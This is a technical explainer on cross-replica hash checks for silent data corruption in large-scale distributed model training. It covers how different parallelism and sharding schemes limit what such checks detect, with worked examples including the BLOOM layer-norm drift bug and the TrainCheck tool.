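# What cross-replica consistency checks miss in tensor-parallel, pipeline-parallel and sharded training

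## What does a cross-replica consistency check compare?

A cross-replica consistency check tests for hidden errors in the training of large neural networks. Companies train these networks on thousands of accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) at once, and several chips usually hold what should be the same numbers. The check computes a fingerprint of each copy, a short value derived from the bits of a tensor (an array of numbers), and compares the fingerprints. A mismatch means that something has gone wrong on at least one chip, but the check misses errors that are identical in every copy.

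Cross-replica consistency checks are meant to detect silent data corruptions, which are wrong results or altered values that raise no error signal. For example, a chip might multiply two numbers incorrectly, and the program would continue with the wrong product. Nobody knows in advance what the weights of a half-trained model should be, so a check that doesn't need a known correct answer is attractive. How many of these errors it catches depends on how engineers have divided the model among the chips and when the error occurs.

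### One training step

Training changes a network's behaviour by adjusting its weights, the numbers in its layers, in many small steps. The simplest way to spread this work over many chips is data parallelism, in which every rank (one process of the training job, usually in charge of one accelerator) holds a replica, a full copy of the model. For example, a four-layer model might be trained on four ranks, A, B, C and D, which must all start from the same weights. According to *Determinism and reproducibility*, AMD's guide to training on its chips, the default is to initialize the weights identically and broadcast them across the data-parallel ranks.

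Each rank then draws a different batch of training samples. NVIDIA's *Training Loop Configuration* gives the global batch size as the product of the micro-batch size, the number of replicas and the number of micro-batches each rank processes before the update. For example, four ranks that each process two micro-batches of four samples have a global batch size of 32.

In the forward pass, a rank runs its samples through layers 1 to 4 and computes the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions were from the actual text. In the backward pass, it works from layer 4 back to layer 1 and computes a gradient for every weight. A weight's gradient is how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. These gradients are local because they reflect only that rank's samples.

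The ranks then run an all-reduce, which sums a tensor across the ranks and gives every rank the sum. Dividing by the number of ranks turns the sum into an average. The training library can start the all-reduce before the backward pass finishes. For example, the wrapper in NVIDIA's *distributed package* splits the gradients into buckets and can sum some of them while the backward pass is still producing others.

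Last, the optimizer on each rank turns the averaged gradient into new weights. It also keeps some state between steps. Adam, a very common optimizer, keeps two running averages per weight. Many runs also store two copies of the weights. The optimizer updates the higher-precision master weights, which are then rounded to produce the low-precision working weights that the forward and backward passes use.

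With R replicas, weights w, optimizer state s, update rule U and a batch B_r on replica r, the step is:

g_r = ∇L(w, B_r)  
G = (g_1 + … + g_R) / R  
(w, s) ← U(w, s, G)

Suppose a weight is 0.50 on all four ranks. The local gradients are 0.3 on A, −0.1 on B, 0.2 on C and 0.0 on D, so their average is 0.1. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 subtracts 0.01, and the weight becomes 0.49 on every rank. The four values agree, even though no rank has sent its weights to another, because each rank started from the same value and applied the same rule to the same average. They will agree after each later step for the same reason. The consistency check tests whether the values have in fact stayed equal.

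### Dividing the model

Large models do not fit on one accelerator, so engineers also cut the model itself into shards, the parts that single ranks hold.

Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across ranks. In the small model, A could hold the left half of every layer's weight matrix and B the right half, with C and D holding the same two halves. A and B now make up one replica, and C and D another. Hugging Face's *megatron_lm.md* explains that the shards of one replica process the same mini-batch and then synchronize their results. This synchronization creates heavy traffic, so engineers usually match the size of a tensor-parallel group to the number of accelerators in one server, where the links are fast (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*).

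Pipeline parallelism puts successive groups of layers, called stages, on different ranks. Rank A would hold layers 1 and 2, and rank B would hold layers 3 and 4. A sends the output of layer 2 to B in the forward pass, and B sends a gradient back to A in the backward pass.

Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains several sub-networks (the experts) and a small router picks a few of them for each token of text. If every layer of the small model has four experts, each of the four ranks can hold one per layer. In the code in the Kempner Institute's *Expert parallelism*, each rank keeps a consecutive slice of the experts and discards the rest. The ranks send each token to whichever ranks hold its experts, which then send the results back. The ranks still work on different batches, as in data parallelism, according to NVIDIA's *Mixture of Experts package*.

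Sharded data parallelism, as in ZeRO and FSDP, removes some of the duplication in plain data parallelism. In a mild form, each of the four ranks has all the weights but keeps the optimizer state for only a quarter of them. The ranks then run the two halves of the all-reduce separately. A reduce-scatter gives each rank the summed gradient for its quarter, the rank updates that quarter, and an all-gather copies the updated quarters to every rank. NVIDIA calls this the distributed optimizer, and a table in its *Mixture of Experts* guide shows that with N ranks, each holds all the weights but only 1/N of the optimizer state. Stronger forms also divide the gradients and weights, and gather a layer's weights shortly before a rank needs them.

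Large runs combine several of these methods, so a rank belongs to several groups. NVIDIA's *core.parallel_state* has separate functions that look up a rank's tensor-parallel, pipeline-parallel and data-parallel groups. The data-parallel group matters most for consistency checks because it contains the ranks that hold the same shard in different replicas. In the tensor-parallel picture above, A and C form one such group, and B and D form the other.

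### Silent data corruption and how often it occurs

Data-centre memory usually carries error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair a flipped bit. These codes do not help when an arithmetic unit computes the wrong number and the memory stores it correctly. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and traced most incidents there to such faults. The faults depended on the input data and the circuit in use. When the team replayed the workload that had raised the alarm, some GPUs produced an incorrect tensor every time and others in as few as 10⁻⁶ percent of replays.

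In one of their cases, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint (a saved training state) on one cluster. The loss spiked in the first two runs, stayed normal in the third and fourth, and spiked again in the fifth, sixth, eighth and ninth, at different steps from before. A software bug would normally cause a failure at the same point in each run. The engineers eventually took the affected machines offline and confirmed a defective GPU.

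There are few published frequencies for silent data corruption, and the best-known ones date from 2024. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to it during a 54-day stretch of pre-training for Llama 3, or one every nine days. The largest Llama 3 model was trained on about 16,000 GPUs. Google estimated that an event occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. Ma and colleagues cite both figures, which cover only events that somebody noticed and traced to a cause, so they are better read as lower bounds. In an engineering post of July 2025, Meta instead gave a figure per chip of about one fault per thousand devices, compared with the one per million it had historically seen from soft-error bit flips. That figure has no time period, so it can't be converted into events per week.

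Comparing bits across replicas during a run can catch faults that pre-deployment tests and loss monitoring miss, at least where there is a copy to compare with. At ByteDance, synthetic stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. Pre-deployment testing found only a quarter of the corruptions, and 40% surfaced around a year after deployment. Ma and colleagues paired each of fifteen machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with a healthy one and trained identical models on both. The pre-training loss stayed similar, but the weights drifted away from those on the healthy machine, so an operator who looks only at the loss curve could miss such a fault for a long time.

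### The check in Megatron Core

Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training large models, includes a version of the check named `check_param_hashes_across_dp_replicas` ("dp" stands for data-parallel). According to NVIDIA's *core.utils*, each rank moves its parameter tensors (its weights) from the GPU to the CPU and computes a SHA-1 hash of each one. SHA-1 is a standard function that turns any input into 160 bits. Flipping a single bit of the input produces an entirely different output, so two unequal tensors have almost no chance of matching by accident. The ranks then all-gather the hashes across the data-parallel replicas, and each rank compares its own hashes with those of the others.

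The function takes the model and one switch, `cross_check`, and returns True or False. By default, the switch is off, and a rank gets True if all its hashes match the corresponding ones on replica 0. With the switch on, a rank gets True only if the hashes match across all replicas. Taken over all ranks, the two settings find the same disagreements, since copies that all equal replica 0 also equal each other. But with the switch off, True on one rank means only that it agrees with its counterpart on replica 0.

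The check hashes the parameters each rank holds, but not the gradients, the activations (the intermediate results of the forward pass) or the optimizer's running averages. In the tensor-parallel example, it compares A's half-layers with C's, and B's with D's. It never compares A with B, because their weights are supposed to differ.

Moving every parameter to the CPU takes time, and NVIDIA cautions against running the function very frequently in the main training loop. In Megatron-LM, the training program built on the library, operators choose how often it runs with the command-line flag `--check-weight-hash-across-dp-replicas-interval`, which appears in NVIDIA's *Megatron-LM to Megatron Bridge Guide*. The matching option in Megatron Bridge, a newer package for configuring such runs, has no default value, and according to NVIDIA's *bridge.training.config*, weight hashes are not checked unless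 someone sets an interval. If the interval is 1,000 steps, a difference that arises just after one check will go undetected for almost 1,000 steps.

### Why weights and not gradients

During normal training, the weights are the natural thing to compare, because data parallelism already requires them to be equal across replicas. Catching an error in the local gradient, before the all-reduce spreads it, would be more useful, but local gradients differ even on healthy hardware because the ranks read different samples. The four local gradients in the example, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.0, were all correct. A hash comparison would report a mismatch at every step, and a looser test, such as checking that gradients are roughly similar in size, could catch only gross errors. Local gradients become comparable when two replicas process the same batch, which ByteDance's engineers arrange when they replay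 a suspicious step.

The replicas must match to the last bit. Computers round after every floating-point operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, can represent only even whole numbers between 256 and 512. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and 256 plus 2 is 258. Neither result indicates a fault. If each rank summed the four local gradients itself in the order they arrived, healthy replicas would soon diverge and their hashes would constantly differ.

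An all-reduce that runs as a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather gives every rank the same sum, because one rank completes the sum for each slice and the others copy the result. To keep weights equal, plain data parallelism then needs only an optimizer update that gives the same output for the same input on every rank. The backward pass can be non-deterministic without affecting this check, because the local gradients all go into one shared sum.

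Comparing recomputed results is more demanding. An engineer can compare activations or gradients from two ranks that process the same batch only if every kernel (a small program that runs on the accelerator) is deterministic and every sum follows a fixed order. For example, NVIDIA's *bridge.recipes.utils.determinism_utils* requires the operator to restrict the communication library to its ring algorithm, forbid non-deterministic algorithms in the transformer layers, fix a workspace setting of the matrix library, and turn off the overlap of tensor-parallel communication with computation. Ma and colleagues achieved determinism with a compiler that fixes the order of instructions, and confirmed that all fifteen of their healthy machines gave exactly the same results for the same computation.

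Reports differ on how much determinism slows training. AMD describes Megatron's deterministic mode as slower, and its example scripts for mixture-of-experts models turn determinism off because it would disable the fast kernels they depend on. Zheng and colleagues measured a difference in step time of no more than 0.01% at ByteDance. Both can be true, since the slowdown depends on whether someone has already written a fast deterministic version of each kernel the model needs.

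### The conditions for detection

A cross-replica comparison exposes a silent error only if all of the following hold.

1. A second copy of the tensor exists. If the job in the tensor-parallel picture consisted of A and B alone, neither would have a partner to compare with.
2. The second copy came from a separate computation that the error did not enter. Suppose that D miscomputes its local gradient as 0.8 instead of 0.0. The average becomes 0.3, and all four ranks move the weight to 0.47. The copies agree and all of them are wrong. If D instead receives the correct average and botches the subtraction, it ends up with, say, 0.59 against 0.49 elsewhere, and the hashes differ.
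3. The same error did not strike both copies. A bug in the optimizer's code alters the weights of every replica in the same way, so the replicas still agree.
4. The comparison takes place before anything overwrites the wrong copy. Under plain data parallelism a deviating weight tends to persist, because later steps add practically the same update to the right value and the wrong one. Under sharded data parallelism the next all-gather can replace it.
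5. The ranks report their fingerprints truthfully. An honest mistake here is fairly harmless, since a miscalculated hash will almost certainly match nothing and raise a false alarm. A rank that deliberately sends the hash its peers expect is another matter.

When all five hold and the hashes differ, comparing two copies doesn't show which one is wrong. With Megatron's default setting and two replicas, replica 0 always returns True because it compares with itself, and replica 1 returns False even if replica 0 is at fault. Meta describes a scheme in which extra "shadow" machines repeat some training steps. If a shadow machine and a live one disagree, training halts and engineers investigate both. With three or more copies, a majority can identify the faulty one, provided that only one has gone wrong. Under that condition, if only C returns False among the four ranks of the plain data-parallel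 example, the fault is in C. If B, C and D all return False and their hashes match one another, the fault is in A.

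## Which parts of a model have a second copy under each kind of parallelism?

The number of copies of a tensor depends on how engineers lay out the job. Suppose that N ranks train a model with tensor parallelism of degree T, pipeline parallelism of degree P and data parallelism of degree D, so that N = T × P × D. Each layer belongs to one pipeline stage, and N/P ranks work on that stage. If those ranks divide a tensor into k different pieces, each piece has

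copies = N / (P × k)

A job on 4,096 GPUs with T = 8, P = 8 and D = 64 has 512 ranks on each stage. Tensor parallelism splits the large weight matrices into eight shards, so k is 8 and each shard has 512/8 = 64 copies, one in every replica of the model.

Layer norms, the small layers that rescale activations between the big matrix multiplications, have many more copies. Megatron-style tensor parallelism leaves them whole because they take up little memory and splitting them would add communication, as Jiang, Zhou and colleagues explain in *Training with Confidence* (2025). With k = 1, a layer-norm weight has 512 copies. The check in Megatron Core compares these only within eight groups of 64, one for each tensor-parallel position.

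The embedding table, which turns each token into a vector, can also have extra copies. Many models reuse this table at the end to turn vectors into scores for the next token. The first and last pipeline stages then each keep a copy, and NVIDIA's *core.distributed.finalize_model_grads* describes a function that all-reduces the table's gradients between the two stages to keep the weights in sync. If tensor parallelism splits the table eight ways, each piece has 2 × 64 = 128 copies. Some diffusion models also keep small embedders on every pipeline rank and use an all-reduce to keep them in sync.

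Experts have far fewer copies. With an expert-parallel degree of 64, the 512 ranks of a stage divide each layer's experts into 64 sets, so each expert has 4,096/(8 × 64) = 8 copies. If the engineers also split every expert eight ways, k rises to 512 and each piece has a single copy. This changes only one setting and uses the same GPUs, but a cross-replica check of the experts then has no second copy to compare and always passes. Experts usually hold most of the weights in such a model, so a passing result would cover only a small part of it.

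Context parallelism adds weight copies because it divides long sequences among ranks that all use the same weights. NVIDIA's *core.distributed.fsdp.src.megatron_fsdp.param_and_grad_buffer* accordingly puts the data-parallel and context-parallel ranks in one group for everything except the experts. A context-parallel degree of 2 would therefore double the copies of a dense shard for a given D.

### What sharding removes

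The counts so far assume plain data parallelism. According to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, stage 1 of ZeRO divides only the optimizer state, stage 2 also divides the gradients, and stage 3, the last, also divides the weights.

In the code for the first two stages in DeepSpeed, Microsoft's training library, each rank flattens its 16-bit weights into one buffer, divides the buffer into near-equal partitions, one per data-parallel rank, and keeps master weights and running averages for only one partition. A partition boundary can fall in the middle of a tensor, so the master weights for one matrix may be spread over several ranks, but within a data-parallel group each master weight is on exactly one rank.

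For a split matrix in the example, k for the master weights is now 8 × 64 = 512, which leaves one copy. The 64 working copies still exist, but they all come from that one master copy. Layer norms keep some real redundancy, because each of the eight tensor-parallel positions has its own data-parallel group and runs ZeRO separately. A layer-norm master weight therefore has eight owners, each computing its own update. A tied embedding's master weight has two owners, one on the first stage and one on the last.

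Stage 3 and FSDP, PyTorch's name for the same idea, leave no lasting second copy of the split matrices. In Megatron's version of FSDP, each rank gathers a layer's weights into temporary buffers, which the program frees after use. While a buffer exists, many ranks hold the same full weights, but comparing these copies would only show whether the gather worked.

*Enhancing Stability for Large Language Models Training in Constrained Bandwidth Networks* (2024) describes a race condition in ZeRO++, a variant of ZeRO that reduces communication. A collective operation could start before a rank had finished partitioning its parameters. Adding explicit synchronization points restored reliable convergence. A race of this kind can corrupt the only stored copy of a shard or send out a bad version of it.

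Hybrid sharding, which lies between full sharding and plain data parallelism, divides the training state among the ranks in a group and keeps a full copy in each group. With groups of 16, the 64 data-parallel ranks form four groups, so each piece of a split matrix has 64/16 = 4 copies. Each group runs its own optimizer update, so the master weights and running averages also have four separately computed copies. An operator should confirm the mode before relying on this, because NVIDIA's Megatron FSDP also has a fully sharded variant of hybrid sharding, and any state that the groups divide among themselves has no spare copies.

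The table applies the formula to the 4,096-GPU example. "State" means the master weights and Adam's two running averages.

| Tensor | Plain data parallelism | ZeRO-1 or ZeRO-2 | ZeRO-3 or FSDP | Hybrid, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split matrix, working weights | 64 | 64 | 1 | 4 |
| Split matrix, state | 64 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Layer norm, working weights | 512 | 512 | 8 | 32 |
| Layer norm, state | 512 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
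| Tied embedding, working weights | 128 | 128 | 2 | 8 |
| Tied embedding, state | 128 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Whole expert, working weights | 8 | 8 | 1 | – |
| Whole expert, state | 8 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Expert split eight ways, weights and state | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |

The dashes mark a combination that does not fit, because it needs a group of 16 ranks and at most eight hold the same expert. ZeRO-3 is less common for a layout like this one. Hugging Face explains that engineers who use pipeline parallelism typically enable only ZeRO stage 1, because stage 2 would need an extra reduce-scatter for every micro-batch and pipelines use many small micro-batches.

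### Counting bytes

With mixed-precision Adam, each weight has a 2-byte working copy, a 4-byte master copy and two 4-byte running averages, or 14 bytes in all. ZeRO-1 leaves 12 of those bytes, about 86%, with one owner, except in the layer norms and tied embeddings. A hash check over the working weights covers only the other 2 bytes.

Hugging Face's figures for BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, fit this arithmetic. A full checkpoint took 2.3 TB, of which the 16-bit weights made up 329 GB, almost exactly one seventh. Microsoft's figure is slightly higher, at 16 bytes per weight (16 TB for a model with a trillion parameters), because it includes the gradients.

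The share with a second copy is much higher when measured by memory in use. Under ZeRO-1 with 64 data-parallel ranks, a weight in a split matrix takes up 64 × 2 + 12 = 140 bytes across the group, and 128 of them hold copies of the working weight. Over 90% of the bytes in memory therefore have a duplicate, although only 14% of the distinct content does. Plain data parallelism would need 64 × 14 = 896 bytes for the same weight, which is why few large runs keep that redundancy.

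Lower precision slightly changes the share of bytes that have only one owner. DeepSpeed can keep the master weights and the optimizer state in 16 bits. With both options on, each weight takes up 8 bytes, 6 of which have one owner.

### Gradients and activations

Gradients have no second copy until the ranks sum them. A full all-reduce then leaves D copies of the sum, but a reduce-scatter leaves only one, even under ZeRO-1.

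When several ranks hold copies of the same gradient sum, comparing the copies just before the optimizer step can expose bugs early. A later fix to DeepSpeed's BF16_Optimizer, an optimizer for training in bfloat16, came with a script that runs on two ranks and prints the norm (the overall size) of each rank's accumulated gradient. The two norms differed before the optimizer step until the fix was applied.

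Activations have no copies across data-parallel ranks, which process different samples, but some have copies within a tensor-parallel group. Hugging Face describes the usual arrangement for a pair of matrices. Each rank multiplies the input by its columns of the first matrix, then multiplies the result by its rows of the second, and an all-reduce sums the partial outputs. Each intermediate result exists on only one rank, but after the all-reduce all eight ranks hold the same output. Each rank then applies the next layer norm to that output, so eight chips do the same calculation.

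Sequence parallelism, a later addition to Megatron, removes this redundancy. It divides the layer-norm work by position in the text, so each rank normalizes only some of the tokens. In pipeline parallelism, the sending and receiving stages hold the same activations, but comparing the two copies tests only the link between the stages.

Sequence parallelism also affects which errors can be found by comparing the spare copies of the layer-norm weights. Suppose a run doesn't use it, and the chip at tensor position 3 of one replica miscalculates a layer-norm gradient. The data-parallel all-reduce spreads the error to position 3 of all 64 replicas, so the replicas still agree with one another. The other seven positions computed that gradient themselves and update their weights correctly. Comparing the weights across tensor positions would therefore catch an error that comparing them across replicas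 would miss, provided the layer-norm kernels give bit-identical results on healthy chips.

With sequence parallelism, the eight tensor-parallel positions process different tokens, and NVIDIA's code all-reduces the layer-norm gradients across them too. An error in one position's gradient therefore reaches all eight, and comparing their copies of the layer-norm weights can find only errors that occur after the sum.

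### How BLOOM's layer norms drifted apart

In 2022, a software bug caused this kind of disagreement, between tensor positions but not between replicas, while BLOOM was being trained. The BigScience collaboration (2022) trained the model on 384 GPUs, with 48 for each replica, so D = 8 and each shard of a split matrix had eight copies. Each piece of the embedding table had 16 copies because the first and last pipeline stages both held it. A layer-norm weight had eight copies at every tensor position.

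The run was small compared with the 16,000-GPU Llama 3 run, and the number of copies isn't fixed for a given model. BigScience's GitHub notes on an earlier run describe eight GPUs, or two nodes, per replica. The team planned to go from 32 nodes to 64 during that run, which would raise the number of copies of each shard from 16 to 32.

BLOOM used DeepSpeed's BF16Optimizer, which was new at the time. Before each update, the optimizer clips the gradients by scaling them all down if their overall norm is too large. Jiang and colleagues report that a bug made it clip the gradients of unsplit layers only on the first GPU of each tensor-parallel group. The layer norms on the other GPUs received unclipped gradients, so their weights slowly drifted from those on the first.

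No exception occurred, and the loss looked fine. The team would normally have discovered the problem only when merging the tensor-parallel pieces into one checkpoint, at the end of training or when the layout changes. They found it after ten days, while investigating another error.

The run had started on 11 March. On 24 March, thomasw21 (2022) opened *Sync layer norm*, a draft change to BigScience's training code, as a stopgap until the team could repair the 32-bit master weights. The change averaged the layer-norm weights and biases over the tensor-parallel ranks in every forward pass. Its first version summed the weights in place, so each forward pass replaced the stored weights with the sum from all ranks, and thomasw21 had to clone the weights before summing them.

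Jiang and colleagues give different figures for the repair time. The introduction to their paper gives 12 days for diagnosis and repair, while its case study gives 9 days after detection to merge the weights and limit the damage. Their conference slides give 4 days, which best fits the dates on the draft change.

To see whether the drift mattered, Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model with four tensor-parallel and two data-parallel ranks. Merging the drifted weights changed the validation loss by 1.1% after 2,000 steps and 3.1% after 4,000. On the test set the differences were 2.7% and 4.7%. The experiment stopped at 4,000 steps and does not show what ten days did to a model of BLOOM's size.

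The BLOOM bug probably came from using one list of parameters, with duplicates removed, both to compute the overall gradient norm and to clip the gradients. The norm must count each weight once, so the program has to skip duplicates. A copy of Megatron-LM's clipping code hosted by Oak Ridge National Laboratory does this with a filter that drops tensor-parallel replicas and counts the embedding only on the first stage. Clipping has to reach every copy, so a program that used the filtered list for clipping would leave the duplicates unclipped. The message of the DeepSpeed commit that fixed the bug supports this explanation, since it lists clipping for the parameters of all tensor-parallel ranks and for the tied weights on the last stage.

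Mistakes in this bookkeeping can also leave all copies in agreement. In another DeepSpeed bug, the code treated every parameter as unsplit and counted only the first tensor-parallel rank's gradients towards the norm. With four tensor-parallel ranks, the norm was off by a factor of about two.

If BLOOM's software had included Megatron's cross-replica check, the check would have passed throughout. All the GPUs at a given tensor position had the same error, so their weights matched. The copies that differed were at different tensor positions, and nobody was comparing them.

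### Inferring equality rules with TrainCheck

Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, an open-source tool, to automatically find rules such as "layer-norm weights match across tensor-parallel ranks". It first records short healthy runs. Wrappers around the training library's functions log each call, and a proxy around the model and optimizer logs changes to their tensors, recording hashes instead of values. The tool also records context, such as the step number and the rank's position in each parallel group.

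TrainCheck then fills in templates. One template requires two variables to be equal. Others require one event to happen inside another, calls to come in a certain order, or a function's arguments or outputs to meet some condition. For the equality template, TrainCheck looks for pairs of variables whose values match somewhere in the record, proposes a candidate rule that variables of that type always match, and sorts all the pairs by whether they obey it.

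Most pairs of weight tensors differ, so they break the rule. In the BLOOM example, only one pair matched for every 38 that did not, and a tool that kept only statistically common patterns would have discarded the rule. TrainCheck instead looks for a precondition that separates the matching pairs from the rest. In a simplified version of the example, both tensors in the matching pair are labeled as not split by tensor parallelism, both are on a GPU, and they come from different tensor-parallel ranks. The non-matching pairs are also on GPUs, so the tool drops that property and keeps the other two. If it finds no precondition, it discards the rule.

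A run on two GPUs was enough to infer this rule. Jiang and colleagues applied the inferred rules to their reproduction of the BLOOM bug. Clipping first took effect in the second training step, and TrainCheck reported a violation in the third. Weights differed across tensor-parallel ranks but not across data-parallel ranks. The comparison is exact, so a difference of 10⁻⁸ in one value triggers a violation.

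In the wider test, TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real errors, each within one training step of the trigger. Detectors that watched the loss, accuracy and gradient norm together found 2, and a checker for tensor shapes found 1. TrainCheck also helped to uncover six new bugs in training libraries. But judging by their descriptions, only three of the 20 errors involved weights that went out of sync, so the score mostly reflects the other templates. The test also provides little evidence about faulty chips, because most of the errors were software bugs.

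On training programs without known bugs, fewer than 2% of the rules TrainCheck had learned from five or six programs raised a false alarm. But when the team investigated one of the new bugs, the tool reported 100 violations, of which only 52 were real. Checking 100 rules typically slowed training by less than 2%, though the slowdown reached a factor of 1.6 on toy models.

All these experiments ran on servers with at most eight GPUs, so the overhead of comparing hashes across thousands of ranks is still unknown. TrainCheck also interferes with `torch.compile`, which is widely used to speed up PyTorch programs, and it can't inspect code below Python. It can miss rules for features that are rare in its example programs. For instance, it couldn't learn to catch one mixture-of-experts bug from randomly chosen tutorials, because only one of the 15 available for DeepSpeed trained a mixture-of-experts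 model.

An operator who wants only the missing comparison for layer norms can get it with less overhead. Megatron's check already hashes these weights on every rank, and the library labels the tensors that tensor parallelism does not split. Also gathering the hashes across the tensor-parallel group would have exposed the BLOOM drift at the first check after it began. The comparison would help less with hardware faults, because it would cover only about 4 million of BLOOM's 176 billion parameters, or 0.002%. BLOOM has 70 layers with two layer norms each, and each layer norm has a weight and a bias of 14,336 numbers.

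## What happens to an error made before or during the gradient all-reduce?

An error in one rank's local gradient reaches every replica within the same step, and the replicas still agree afterwards. Suppose that rank k adds an error e to its gradient. The all-reduce then gives every rank

G′ = (g_1 + … + (g_k + e) + … + g_R) / R = G + e/R

All the replicas then make the same update, so their fingerprints match. With 64 replicas, an error of 1.28 in one entry of one replica's gradient shifts the mean for that entry by 1.28/64 = 0.02. If the true mean was 0.01, the optimizer receives 0.03 on all 64 replicas, and no rank holds a copy of the right value.

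When a run also splits the model into shards, the all-reduce spreads an error in one shard's gradient to the same shard of every replica. The error usually doesn't affect other shards in that step. Gradient clipping is an exception, because a large error can make it scale down the gradients of every shard.

Dividing by R protects against some errors much better than others. A bfloat16 number has eight exponent bits, which set its order of magnitude. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that flipping exponent bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies a value by 2 to the power 2^j, and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides by the same factor. For a gradient of 0.01, four of the eight bits are 0, and flipping them multiplies the gradient by 2, 4, 16 or 2^128. With 64 replicas, each of the three smaller factors shifts the mean by at most 0.0023, while the largest shifts it by about 5 × 10³⁴. Smaller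 gradients are more exposed. For a gradient of 0.00001, one of the flips multiplies the value by 65,536, which leaves the mean about a thousand times too large even after the division.

Averaging doesn't dilute infinities or NaNs ("not a number", the result of an invalid operation). One NaN in one local gradient makes the averaged gradient NaN on every rank, which is at least easy to notice.

Adam limits what a huge but finite error can do in one step, because it divides the running average of the gradient by the square root of the running average of its square. With common settings (decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999), one enormous gradient moves its weight by the same amount on every replica, about three learning rates in the first step and about 32 in total as the momentum decays. These figures hardly depend on e or R once e/R is far above the usual gradient. The average of the squares takes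 much longer to recover than the momentum. After a gradient 1,000 times the usual size, later updates to that weight start out about 32 times too small on every replica and need thousands of steps to return to normal.

### Sums inside a layer

Tensor parallelism creates the same problem inside a single layer, where the ranks of a group add up their partial outputs. They don't divide the sum, so an error enters the output at full size. Suppose the correct value of one output is 5, with rank A contributing 2 and rank B contributing 3. If B computes 3.5 instead, both ranks receive 5.5 and continue with it, so comparing their copies of the output would not reveal the error.

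The wrong output feeds into the later layers, and the backward pass carries its effects to the earlier ones. One bad partial sum can therefore alter the replica's local gradients for most of the model. The data-parallel all-reduce divides these errors by R and distributes them to every replica.

Ma and colleagues had to work around this spread when they compared faulty machines with healthy ones. They compared the output of each attention or feed-forward block just before the ranks summed their partial results, because the sum would have carried wrong values to other ranks' shards. They then replaced the faulty machine's values with the healthy machine's, so the next block started from correct inputs.

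Expert parallelism can spread one error to several local gradients. A rank that holds an expert processes tokens from many other ranks, and if its arithmetic fails, it returns a wrong output to each of them. The all-reduce then sums the errors in the local gradients, so the mean can shift by more than any one rank's error divided by R.

### The two halves of a ring all-reduce

Errors can also arise during the all-reduce, and whether fingerprints expose them depends on when they occur. *Checkmate* (2025) describes the ring as the most widely used all-reduce algorithm in NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library. In this algorithm, the ranks form a circle, and each divides its gradient into as many chunks as there are ranks.

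In the earlier example, the four local gradients are 0.3 on A, −0.1 on B, 0.2 on C and 0.0 on D. In the reduce-scatter for the chunk that contains them, A sends 0.3 to B. B adds its own −0.1 and sends 0.2 to C, which adds 0.2 and sends 0.4 to D. D adds 0.0 and now holds the finished sum, 0.4. The other three chunks are summed the same way, starting from different ranks, so each rank ends up with one finished chunk. In the all-gather, the ranks only copy values. D sends its 0.4 to A, A passes it to B, and B passes it to C. Each rank then divides by four and gets the mean, 0.1.

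Suppose C computes 0.8 instead of 0.4 during the reduce-scatter. D uses the wrong value to finish the sum and sends the result round the ring, so every rank computes a mean of 0.2. If the link from A to B instead corrupts the finished 0.4 into 0.9 during the all-gather, B and C receive the wrong value, but D and A already have the right one. The table shows the weight on each rank after one step of plain gradient descent from 0.50, with a learning rate of 0.1.

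| | A | B | C | D | Do the fingerprints match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 0.4900 | 0.4900 | 0.4900 | 0.4900 | Yes |
| C adds wrongly in the reduce-scatter | 0.4800 | 0.4800 | 0.4800 | 0.4800 | Yes |
| Link from A to B fails in the all-gather | 0.4900 | 0.4775 | 0.4775 | 0.4900 | No |

*The Adventure of the Errant Hardware* (Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani, 2023) reports the all-gather pattern from a real training run at Adept, an AI company. The team compared checksums of the parameters and optimizer state across machines. Sometimes a single machine disagreed with the rest, as they expected from a fault. But they also found a third of the machines sharing one checksum and the other two thirds sharing another. It was practically impossible for so many machines to have made the same mistake independently, but a single corrupted transfer in the all-gather explained the split.

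A majority vote can't reliably identify which ranks hold the wrong value in such a case. If the first hop of the all-gather, from D to A, fails, then A, B and C all receive the wrong value and only D has the right one, so a vote would wrongly identify D as faulty. With 64 ranks and every hop equally likely to fail, the wrong copies outnumber the right ones about half the time. Finding which chunk differs is more useful, because the rank that finished reducing that chunk always has the value from before the failed transfer. Gradient clipping can make the chunk harder to identify, because the wrong entry changes the gradient norm on the affected ranks, which may then rescale all their other gradients by a different factor.

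All the additions happen in the reduce-scatter, so a faulty adder always produces the kind of error that fingerprints miss. A faulty link is about equally likely to corrupt the reduce-scatter or the all-gather, since both move the same amount of data. But links tend to be better protected than arithmetic. Ma and colleagues note that network traffic between their machines carries parity checks or error-correcting codes.

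Elsen and colleagues hope that a machine that makes undetectable errors will sooner or later make a detectable one too, so that engineers can return to a checkpoint old enough to be clean. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this some support, since hash checks in that project caught defective GPUs as well as bugs in the communication code. But this doesn't show that most defective GPUs get caught this way. Matrix multiplications run on tensor cores, specialized circuits that the optimizer's entry-by-entry arithmetic normally doesn't use. A GPU with a defective tensor core could therefore corrupt gradients for weeks and still do the optimizer's arithmetic correctly. Defects can also be very specific. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (2026), Lei, Zheng and colleagues traced one incident at ByteDance to a matrix multiplication that failed only for inputs in certain numerical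 ranges.

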